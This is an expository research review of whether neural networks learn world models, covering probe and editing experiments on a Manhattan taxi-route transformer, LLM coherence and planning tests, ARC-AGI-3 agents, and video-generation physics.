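They trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to test whether the network also represents where each turn leads. Each probe predicted the next intersection from the network's activations during ordinary rides. They kept a quarter of the starting intersections out of the probes' training. For those intersections, the probes picked the correct next one from 4,516 candidates in 89.2% of tests, which included turns the taxi did not take. With shuffled answers, the probes were correct in 0.03%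 of tests.

Another test used the network's own computation instead of probes trained on the true map. The researchers inserted one intersection's direction into an otherwise neutral prompt, gave the network a turn to make, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. A high score is good evidence that the network stores the streets, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In a smaller network followed through training, the top-five score fell from 59% to 32% while its driving improved.

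### Moving the taxi inside the network

The best evidence that the network uses its map comes from editing the position it represents internally. Suppose two intersections, X and T, are each one turn away from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi arrives at X, the researchers subtract the direction representing X from the activations at layer 11 and add the one representing T. If the network uses this internal position to choose turns, it should now make the turn that would reach the destination from T.

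It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% when the researchers made no edit and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections. They had chosen the layer and the strength of the edit on those same cases, so a larger test of nearly 25,000 cases is more informative. In that test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections. All of these cases came one turn into a ride and one turn from the destination, so they show that the network uses its map in easy conditions.

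The network keeps track of its position mostly by updating its last known position, rather than by adding up every turn since the start. On rides of 27 to 34 turns, erasing the record of past positions from the activations cut the accuracy of the position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the most recent past position raised accuracy to 60%, keeping six raised it to 91.7%, and keeping twenty raised it to 99.2%. Erasing the record of past turns instead made almost no difference.

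Position determines which turns are legal, but not which are useful. To choose useful turns, the network represents the direction of the destination as an angle in a two-dimensional part of its activations, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. The angle they read from the activations was typically off by 18°. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction over the next 12 turns, also to within about 18°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

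They also found a single direction in the activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Adjusting it shortened the typical successful route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest possible length, while the share of rides that reached the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. The network was trained only on random walks, so its map evidently supports more direct routes than those it was trained to imitate.

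### How the network loses its place

A space of 1,600 dimensions can't hold 4,516 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can use overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The Manhattan network packs its intersections more tightly than it has to, with 90% of the variation among them in 244 dimensions. This overlap causes interference, because a signal for one intersection also raises the readings for others that overlap with it.

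Let $w$ be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, $\theta$ the angle between its direction and that of some wrong intersection, and $\varepsilon$ the amount of unrelated activity, or noise, along the wrong direction. The reading for the true intersection is $w$, and the reading for the wrong one is $w\cos\theta + \varepsilon$. The wrong intersection therefore has the higher reading when

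$$\varepsilon > w(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The angle between an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space averages 48°, so the neighbour automatically gets about two-thirds of the true intersection's signal. The table uses the formula to show how much noise would give a wrong intersection a stronger signal than the true one. The top row gives the strength to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals in some of their tests, and the other rows give strengths typical of increasingly serious errors.

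| Strength of true signal | Noise needed, large overlap ($\cos\theta = 0.65$) | Noise needed, some overlap ($0.38$) | Noise needed, almost no overlap ($0.08$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 178 | 316 | 468 |
| 360 | 126 | 223 | 331 |
| 244 | 85 | 151 | 224 |
| 171 | 60 | 106 | 157 |

The milder errors typically had a noise level of 56. At full strength, the noise would have to be about three times that for even a closely overlapping intersection to win. At a strength of 171, noise barely above the typical level is enough, and an intersection with almost no overlap can win with less noise than the closely overlapping one needed at full strength.

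The true signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides meet both conditions, so the network had almost no training on them. The trips used to draw the implied map had much more distant destinations, and 5.4% of their states met both conditions. That 5.4% produced 57.4% of the illegal turns, so an illegal turn was about 24 times as likely in those states as in the others.

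Noise also increases as a ride gets longer. The effect of distance to the destination is harder to explain, because the taxi's position doesn't depend on where it is going. Yet when the researchers replaced a nearby destination with a distant one and changed nothing else, the position signal weakened in 86.5% of 800 cases. They suspect that the network learned to do this, but they don't know why.

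Once a wrong intersection is active, the turns that are legal there become more likely. The researchers showed this by adding the direction of a wrong intersection to 400 healthy states late in rides. At three increasing strengths, the network's preferred turn became illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases, and all of those turns were legal at the added intersection. Adding a random direction at the highest strength produced illegal turns in 12% of cases.

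They sorted 1,681 illegal turns from the map trips by what had gone wrong just beforehand. They then removed the noise from the position signal and measured how much of the probability of illegal turns disappeared:

| Failure | Share of illegal turns | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one has the highest reading | 80% |
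| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection has the highest reading, but wrong ones still make illegal turns more likely | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | A wrong intersection with little or no overlap has the highest reading | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Far from the destination late in a ride, a signal to stop becomes active and noise is high | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% were unlucky random choices of turns to which the network gave almost no probability.

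These results strongly support the claim that a corrupted position signal causes the illegal turns, but they give weaker support to the emphasis on superposition. In full corruption, the intersection with the highest reading barely overlaps with the true one, and Beckmann and colleagues describe this as outside the superposition regime. Tight packing also doesn't predict how often a wrong intersection has the highest reading. A smaller network, which also learned to predict its own next internal state, packs its intersections closer together, with nearest neighbours 42° apart on average. Yet on the map trips, a wrong intersection had the highest reading at only 0.24% of its steps, compared with 1.52% for the large network. Overlap makes confusion possible, but the strength and cleanness of the signal seem to matter more.

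### Why many slips do no harm

Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal turns, and the network tends to give intersections with the same set similar directions. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows.

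Suppose the taxi is at a corner with exits to the east and south, and the network confuses it with a corner two miles away that has the same exits. If the network chooses east, the turn is still legal. At the next step, it can use several earlier positions, most of them correct, to recover its place. When the network recovered from an error like this, the wrong intersection typically shared all of its legal turns with the true one, compared with a third of them when the network didn't recover.

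The large network slips on 1.52% of steps, so a ride of 60 turns would contain almost one slip on average, yet only 8.5% of the map trips included an illegal turn. The network's grouping of intersections by their legal turns probably explains part of that difference. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers didn't compare the network with one that arranges intersections differently.

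In their 2025 work on orbits and Othello, Vafa and colleagues treated the same kind of grouping as a weakness because it suggested that a network had learned which moves are legal instead of the full state. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller network during training, and their results suggest that the grouping can be an early stage of learning the full state. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, the network could already identify the exact set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but the position could be read with at least 90% accuracy for only 22%. By the end of training, nearly all intersections met that threshold, and 89% were still grouped by their legal turns.

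The two views are compatible. A network that treats corners with the same exits as the same corner will still keep a taxi on real streets, but it would give wrong answers to questions such as which of two corners is farther north. Whether this error is harmful depends on what people use the network for.

### Another look at detours and compression

The damage from forced detours comes from repeating them, not from each turn being unexpected. Beckmann and colleagues compared the position signal before and after each turn and found no distinct drop after forced ones. The turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability almost always leads away from the destination, so when the researchers forced such turns at 75% of steps, the taxi was typically still about 30 turns away after 60 turns. Nearly a third of the states in these rides were at least 40 turns from the start and 20 from the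 destination, compared with 0.4% in ordinary rides.

Of 10,000 rides with such detours, 63.6% ended at the destination, 25.6% included an illegal turn, and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. Full corruption accounted for about half of the illegal turns, a larger share than in the map trips.

The researchers also found that distance to the destination explained much of the poor compression score. They took pairs of 12-turn routes that ended at the same intersection and changed only the destination. When the destination was at most four turns away, 98.3% of the pairs passed the compression test. When it was more than 60 turns away, 16.7% passed. In 99.8% of all tests, the network's activations still identified the correct intersection for both routes.

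The same two histories can therefore pass or fail the compression test depending on how much of the ride remains. The network made 0.06 illegal turns per thousand with the nearest destinations and 9.18 with the farthest. At the higher rate, about half of all 85-turn continuations would contain an illegal turn, and the test requires 30 continuations to pass. When this network fails the test, it has usually got lost later in the ride, rather than failed to recognise that the two routes ended in the same place.

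Compression scores can also be misleadingly high, because a model can make the same wrong predictions after two different histories. After only 200 training steps, the smaller network scored 0.404, although just 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal turns.

### Restoring the position

If the network fails mainly because it loses track of its location, correcting the location should help. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction to the activations after every turn and repeated all three tests.

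| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map trips with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Success with adversarial detours at 75% of steps | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement shows that the later layers can use a correct position when they receive one. But an intersection's direction encodes its legal turns, so adding it gives the network much of the information it needs to choose a legal turn. The researchers also had to follow the taxi on the real street map to know which direction to add. The edit therefore helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical fix, since anyone with that map can already find a route with an ordinary search algorithm.

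About three-quarters of the detour failures and two-thirds of the compression failures remained after the edit. Losing track of position may be only part of the cause, or an edit of fixed strength at a single layer may not fully restore the position signal. In some detour failures, the model also stopped in the wrong place instead of making an illegal turn, and a clearer position signal may do less to prevent that.

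### The networks trained on efficient routes

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two original networks:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose exact set of legal turns was recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
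| Intersections where the position edit usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Both networks can track direction but seem to have a poor map, probably because efficient routes contain less information about the streets than random ones do.

The maps may be better than some of these numbers suggest. Both the test of legal turns and distinction recall penalise a network that has learned to avoid wasteful turns. The position scores also depend on the method. In a separate test of the shortest-path network, the averaging method found the right intersection 53.9% of the time, while a trained linear probe found it 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% in the original experiment.

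But edits along the probe's directions changed the next turn as intended in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for edits along the averages. The 12.7% evidently understates how much information about position the shortest-path network's activations contain, but much of that information seems to have little effect on what the network does. Nobody has shown that either network has and uses an accurate map, so the original conclusion about them still holds.

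Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that a network had learned to give nearly perfect directions without a coherent model of the streets, and that its performance "cratered" when 1% of streets were blocked. Only the networks trained on efficient routes did badly at that rate. Beckmann and colleagues found a good map in a different network, the one trained on random walks, so their study does not explain away the most widely reported failure.

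### Having a map and using it

To rule out occasional mistakes as the explanation, Vafa and colleagues used a control that changed single directions in valid routes. This didn't reproduce what happens when a network gets its current position wrong and continues from the wrong intersection. A fairer control would simulate a driver with a perfect map who sometimes confuses one corner with another, mostly late in long trips. Neither group reports such a test.

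Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the world in terms of outputs alone, so the random-walk network has not recovered it, whatever its activations contain. The same network does have a causal world model, to a good approximation, under Li and colleagues' definition, which concerns the activations. Li and colleagues also allow for mixed cases, in which a world model explains only part of a network's behaviour.

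The claim that the network had failed to learn the streets was also a claim about why it made errors, so the definitions alone can't settle it. For the random-walk network, that explanation now looks wrong. Its behaviour is still incoherent in the sense that Vafa and colleagues defined, and an impossible route is useless to a passenger whatever caused it. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to improve the network. If the map were missing, it would need to learn more about the streets, whereas this network needs to keep better track of its position on long, unusual rides.

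A network can also have a map and not use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if researchers can read it but it doesn't help cause the response. They gave language models a random walk over a hidden grid in which each position was an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing". As the walk got longer, the models' activations for the words came to reflect the grid's layout.

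The models usually named a valid next word when they continued the walk immediately. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, even though their activations reflected the grid just as well. In another task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "move two rows down", and had to apply it to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule does not fully explain the low accuracy.

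Editing the position represented in the random-walk network changes its next turn, so its map does affect its output. The network uses the map on almost every step but loses track of its position in conditions it rarely encountered in training. This intermediate case is easy to miss if we ask only whether a model has a world model. Beckmann and colleagues propose asking separately whether a network represents the environment, tracks its own position in it, can identify the legal moves and can choose the useful ones.

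Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but their 2025 paper, which predates the new study, contains two objections to this kind of evidence. One is that a network's internal mechanisms "may not reflect how a model actually behaves on new data". The other is that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses.

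Beckmann and colleagues answer the second objection well, since their edits changed the network's turns as the map predicts. They also answer the first objection for unusual rides, where the faults they found in the position signal account for most of the illegal turns, but they don't answer it for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues' method would test the network on new tasks by fine-tuning it on a few examples of a new fact about intersections and checking whether it gives the same answer for every route that ends at the same corner. Neither group has reported trying this on the Manhattan networks.

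## Do large language models fail in the same way?

Researchers can test how well a general-purpose language model understands a small world without fine-tuning it first, because it can take new questions in words. Vafa and colleagues did this in 2024 with seating puzzles. Much like the Manhattan networks, the language models of that time did well on the usual task but gave inconsistent answers to closely related questions. Models have since improved enormously, and some of the older failures have almost disappeared.

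### The seating puzzles

In the puzzles, A, B and C sit in three seats, and the state is the set of arrangements, among the six, that are still possible. The statements "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because each leaves only the two arrangements with B and C at opposite ends.

Vafa and colleagues first gave each model seating puzzles whose statements determined who sat in every seat. They then measured compression and distinction recall. For compression, they used 100 states, each described in two ways. A model failed on a state if its answer about any of five further statements changed with the description. They prompted the models to reason step by step before answering.

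| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper's main text says that no model scored above 0.40 on compression, and its appendix says none scored above 0.35, but its results table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). The table is more likely to be right, because the highest score among the other seven models is exactly 0.35, which suggests that nobody updated the text after adding Qwen.

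GPT-4 solved every puzzle and still failed about four in five compression tests. A state passes only if all five pairs of answers agree, so a model can fail that often with far fewer than four in five of its answers wrong. If the pairs were independent, an agreement rate of 73% would produce GPT-4's score, since $0.73^5 \approx 0.21$. A model would reach about that rate by answering 84% of the individual questions correctly. This is still a poor result for a world with only six arrangements, which a person could write down. The coherence questions were also a little harder than the puzzles, because they often left several arrangements open and asked what was possible rather than who sat where.

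All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, measures how far the models and settings in published tests trail the best ones available. It notes that this lag doesn't make a finding false. GPT-4's scores are still good evidence about GPT-4, but we can infer little from them about a model released in 2026.

### The same rules under different names

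Newer models have improved most clearly on planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks, delivering goods by truck and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each task listed the objects, the starting state, the goal and the exact rules for every action. The model had to write out a full sequence of actions without tools, and a separate program checked that every step was legal and that the plan reached the goal.

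The researchers then replaced every name in every task, such as "drive", "truck" and "city", with a random string, but kept the rules the same. A traditional planning program solves exactly the same tasks either way, but a model that depends on what it has read about trucks should do much worse.

| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
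| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Best traditional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

When the names changed, GPT-4.1 no longer solved any tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many as before. Recognising the old puzzles under their new names can't account for much of Gemini's success. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified Sokoban, the block puzzle and two other domains from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. Yet the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the ones it didn't.

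Some of the plans were also very long, including a valid one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it would complete a plan that long about once in 35 million attempts. The plan came from an elevator domain with a lot of repetition, so it is an easy case, but models from a few years earlier had trouble with short plans.

These results don't show that the models are sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the tasks, and it solved 36 of the 45 elevator tasks, while the traditional planner solved all of them. Many of the tasks are very large, with up to 477 blocks to stack, and the results don't show how many failures came from misapplying a rule rather than running out of space for reasoning.

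*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results in FLUX, a new game whose rules are written in ordinary English. Language models won about 11% of games, compared with about 79% for agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the game. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state. But the agents had practised the game and received its exact state, and a single case study can't separate the effects of those two advantages.

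### Writing the state down

Written reasoning probably explains much of the improvement in planning. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many updates it can carry out before it produces the next token, but it can get around this limit by writing the updates out. On the line of five positions, a model can write "position 2, right, position 3, left, position 2". Each update then needs only the last position and the next move, so the model no longer has to work out the position from the whole history every time, although the earlier text can still affect the answer.

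Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 largely to training for problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced far more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This suggests that reasoning helps, but successive models differ in many other ways. Writing out steps is not enough by itself, since GPT-4 did so on the seating puzzles and still contradicted itself.

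Lepori and colleagues tested this more directly. When they limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, it often did worse both at continuing a random walk over a hidden grid and at applying a new rule to that grid. But when they turned reasoning off in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, its performance sometimes improved substantially. They speculate that faulty written reasoning had been overriding a usable internal representation.

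### Maps that nobody states

The planning tasks gave the models every rule, but in Lepori and colleagues' tasks, a model has to infer a hidden line or grid from a list of words before it can apply a rule such as "move two rows down".

The open models were about 40% accurate on the four-by-four grid. For the rule "move one row down", that is not far above the 33% they would get by picking a random neighbour of the given word. That strategy never works for "two rows down", so the same score on that rule is better evidence that the models used the grid.

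Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini 2.5 models using walks of 1,500 words. Some of these models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Yet all except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at continuing a walk, especially on grids.

Continuing a walk is easier because it requires only a list of neighbours. In a walk of 1,500 words over a grid of 16, each word appears about 94 times, so the prompt repeatedly shows which words can follow it. To move two rows down, a model has to combine these local facts into a layout. Similarly, the Manhattan networks trained on efficient routes produced almost perfect next turns but had no good map.

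Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so they had no trouble learning them from examples. They had more trouble building the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grading didn't check whether they had put the words in the right places. Telling the models the grid's size in advance improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect.

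*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports a similar split with more realistic material. It tests models with spatial questions about visual scenes converted into detailed text with coordinates. The models handled local questions well but fell significantly short on global consistency, and explicit spatial reasoning helped considerably. Neither set of results establishes how the newest models would do, and Lepori and colleagues' four strongest models all date from 2025.

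### Defining a concept and using it

Nobody can list the states of a concept such as a haiku or the sunk-cost fallacy, so there is no true automaton to compare a model against. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for incoherence without needing one.

They start from the reason that exams work for people. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it. More formally, an interpretation $f$ of a concept labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

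$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*.$$

Passing the exam therefore shows that a person understands the concept, but only because humans can misunderstand it in so few ways. A language model's interpretation might lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, so it could match $f^*$ on every exam question and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. The argument resembles the one about underspecification in training.

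Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples of the concept, produce new examples and edit existing ones. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, but the reported rate is 0.55 because the researchers double the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1.

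That is a lot of mistakes for models that had just defined the concept correctly, but the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. The argument is convincing for a poem that doesn't rhyme, but less so for a borderline case of a psychological bias.

The researchers tested whether the models' misconceptions were consistent or conflicting by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation whether that text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. Reasoning can't be the only cause of the difference, because DeepSeek-V3, which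 doesn't reason at length, scored 0.13.

DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself about 98% of the time, but it was not much better than the others at using concepts correctly. Its failure rate was 0.47 for classifying and 0.52 for editing, and the editing rate tied for the worst of the seven models. Its mistakes may therefore be closer to those of a coherent but false world model. However, the self-check is fairly easy to pass because a model can choose an obvious example.

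The reasoning models had no clear advantage on a broader version of the check. Each model answered a standard exam question, wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then disagreed with that answer when grading it. On the same scale, o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.50, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o. Such contradictions had evidently not disappeared by 2025, and the study has no results for later models.

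### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the benchmark's creators, says they designed it to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A player earns full marks for clearing a level in as few actions as a human baseline, a quarter of the marks for clearing it in twice as many, and none for failing to clear it.

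Scores on the 25 public games rose quickly in 2026, and they depended heavily on the software around the model. The first pair of results below comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) and the others from *Algebraic World Model* (2026).

| Model | Set-up | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Model alone | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | With memory and an executable world model | 85.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard test, no code execution | 40.7 |
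| Claude Opus 5 | With an explicit world model in code | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | With code execution | 100.0 |

The successful systems write their world model as a program, an explicit simulator like those used in reinforcement learning. The agent runs the program on the actions it has already taken, compares the predicted boards with the real ones and rewrites the code when they differ. It then uses the program to search for a plan and plays only the selected plan in the real game. In one game, the agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* checked a stored plan of 42 actions against twenty real frames while carrying it out.

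A program of this kind avoids much of the incoherence found in sequence models. Two histories that lead to the same stored state have the same predicted future, because one function computes every next state. The agent can also test the program against its records, which is much harder with a pattern spread over a network's activations. But the language model still has to write the right program, and it often needs several attempts. The system in *Algebraic World Model* recorded 742 pieces of executable knowledge across the games and later withdrew 143 of them.

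A coherent program can still be wrong, because many programs can reproduce the same few dozen recorded moves yet predict different results for the next one. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports uneven results across games and between runs of the same game, and suggests that agents may commit too early to a model that is wrong or too specific. Keeping several candidate programs in parallel might help.

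The code also isn't the only reason for the gap between 40.7 and 99.9. In 22 of the 25 games, the agent had practised in unscored sessions before the scored run in *Algebraic World Model*. The newest models may not need an explicit world model to win, either. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared several ways of deciding when a coding agent should build and use one, including direct reasoning without one. Every condition now averages at least 98.68 on the public games. An executable model still reduced the number of actions for the GPT-6.2 models, but the Claude models didn't build one unless prompted.

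### Reaching the goal with the wrong rule

A model can win a game without a correct account of its rules. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied this in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In one game, the player has to change a key until it matches a goal, and stepping on a white plus rotates the key. The model stepped on the plus and took the flash that signals a match to mean that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened.

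The goal would have opened under either explanation, so its opening gave no evidence of the mistake. The model recognised only later that the plus had never gone away. In 9 of 18 human games, the player turned the key again before entering the goal, which undid the match but gave another look at what the plus did. The model did the same in one of its four games. Four games are too few for a firm comparison, and Aioanei and colleagues acknowledge that people may have had other reasons for going back.

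The model often had the evidence it needed. Aioanei and colleagues examined eight levels where one play had gone much worse than another. In six, the model had found a useful rule during the worse play but then misread information in its own tool output. In one game, the model found the next step of a successful play in 1 of 16 replies when given general advice to check its work, and in 11 of 16 when a note stated the fact it had missed. But across 975 complete plays, a package that included such notes raised the average score only from 18.84 to 19.19, well within the margin of error.

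They also returned to four points in failed plays and let the model continue ten times from each, without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks the knowledge to succeed. The same caution applies to the seating puzzles, because GPT-4 might sometimes have given different answers to the same description if the researchers had asked twice.

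### An answer that nobody had published

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Gil Kalai covered in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026). The conjecture held that any two corners of a flat-sided shape in many dimensions are joined by a path along its edges, with a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. No model could have copied the disproof from its training data, because nobody had found one before. Models can therefore succeed on new questions, but it is harder to find out where that success stops.

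A proof differs from a coherence score as evidence because one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail, while a model recovers a world only if it is right after every history. Lean, a proof checker that rejects any invalid step, also accepted the Hirsch disproof. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 500 attempts, and a checker like Lean can identify it. The Hirsch disproof may not have taken many attempts, but a finished proof can't show how reliable the model is without a checker.

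The limits are also hard to find because little is public about the largest models' training data. Vafa and colleagues built the Manhattan routes themselves, so they could choose detours that the training data lacked. A language model's training data are vast and varied, and may include a game's rules, thousands of examples and discussions of typical mistakes. This variety probably makes the models more robust than networks trained only on directions, but a test that looks new may already be in the training data.

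ARC-AGI-3's public games have the same problem, since they had been available for months by the time GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on them. The 110 hidden games in the benchmark's 2026 competition are a cleaner test, but entries must run on a single graphics card without network access, which rules out the largest models. The best of Aioanei and colleagues' nine runs on the hidden games scored 34.38.

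## Do video generators and robot simulators fail in the same way?

A filmed scene has no list of legal next moves, so researchers can't score a video model the way they score a network that plays Othello. Instead, they compare its videos with simulator output or recordings of real events. Like the Manhattan networks, video models predict familiar situations well, do badly in unusual ones, and drift over long sequences. It is less clear whether they also contain an accurate world model that they fail to use.

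### How a model produces frames

Many video generators are diffusion models. During training, an encoder compresses each video into a smaller array of numbers. The model receives this array with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise, removes the noise a little at a time, and passes the result to a decoder that turns it into frames. A text prompt or a few opening frames can steer the process. An action-conditioned model also receives commands, such as the movements of a robot's arm, and generates the frames that should follow. For long videos, it builds on frames it has already generated, so its errors can carry forward.

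Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, describe what such a model would have to work out. Let $z_t$ be the state of the scene at frame $t$, such as the position and velocity of every object. The laws of motion $F$ determine the next state, and a rendering function $R$ turns each state into an image $I_t$:

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \delta F(z_t), \qquad I_t = R(z_t),$$

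where $\delta$ is the time between frames. The model receives the images but never the states.

An image can therefore look realistic and still show the wrong state. A gripper holding an apple looks as realistic as an empty gripper, so realism alone can't show which one the robot's movements should have produced. Some images also contain too little information to identify the state. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, a difference of about a pixel decided whether it could pass through, and their model produced plausible videos with the wrong result. Text prompts add another ambiguity. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model represents the scene's dynamics or because the prompt mentioned falling.

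### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues avoided these ambiguities by training models from scratch on simple two-dimensional simulations of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. They used 30,000 to 3 million videos for each scenario and models with 22 million to 310 million parameters. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the balls' velocities, and generated the rest of the video. The researchers then compared the velocities in the generated videos with the true ones.

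For a ball moving at constant speed, a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an average error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range. Measuring velocities from the true videos already gives an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, a medium-sized model's error outside the training range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

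This failure is striking because the models only had to keep the ball moving at the same speed. In further experiments, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When they showed it a ball at a speed in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. When they included some speeds from the gap in the training data, without increasing the total number of videos, the model did much better on the rest of the gap.

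In another experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. When the researchers gave the model opening frames with a blue ball or a red square, the ball turned into a square and the square turned into a ball in all 1,400 tests. The training videos fit two rules equally well, "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square", so this is a case of underspecification, and the model's inductive bias favoured the wrong rule. By pairing other properties in the same way, Kang and colleagues found that colour had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape.

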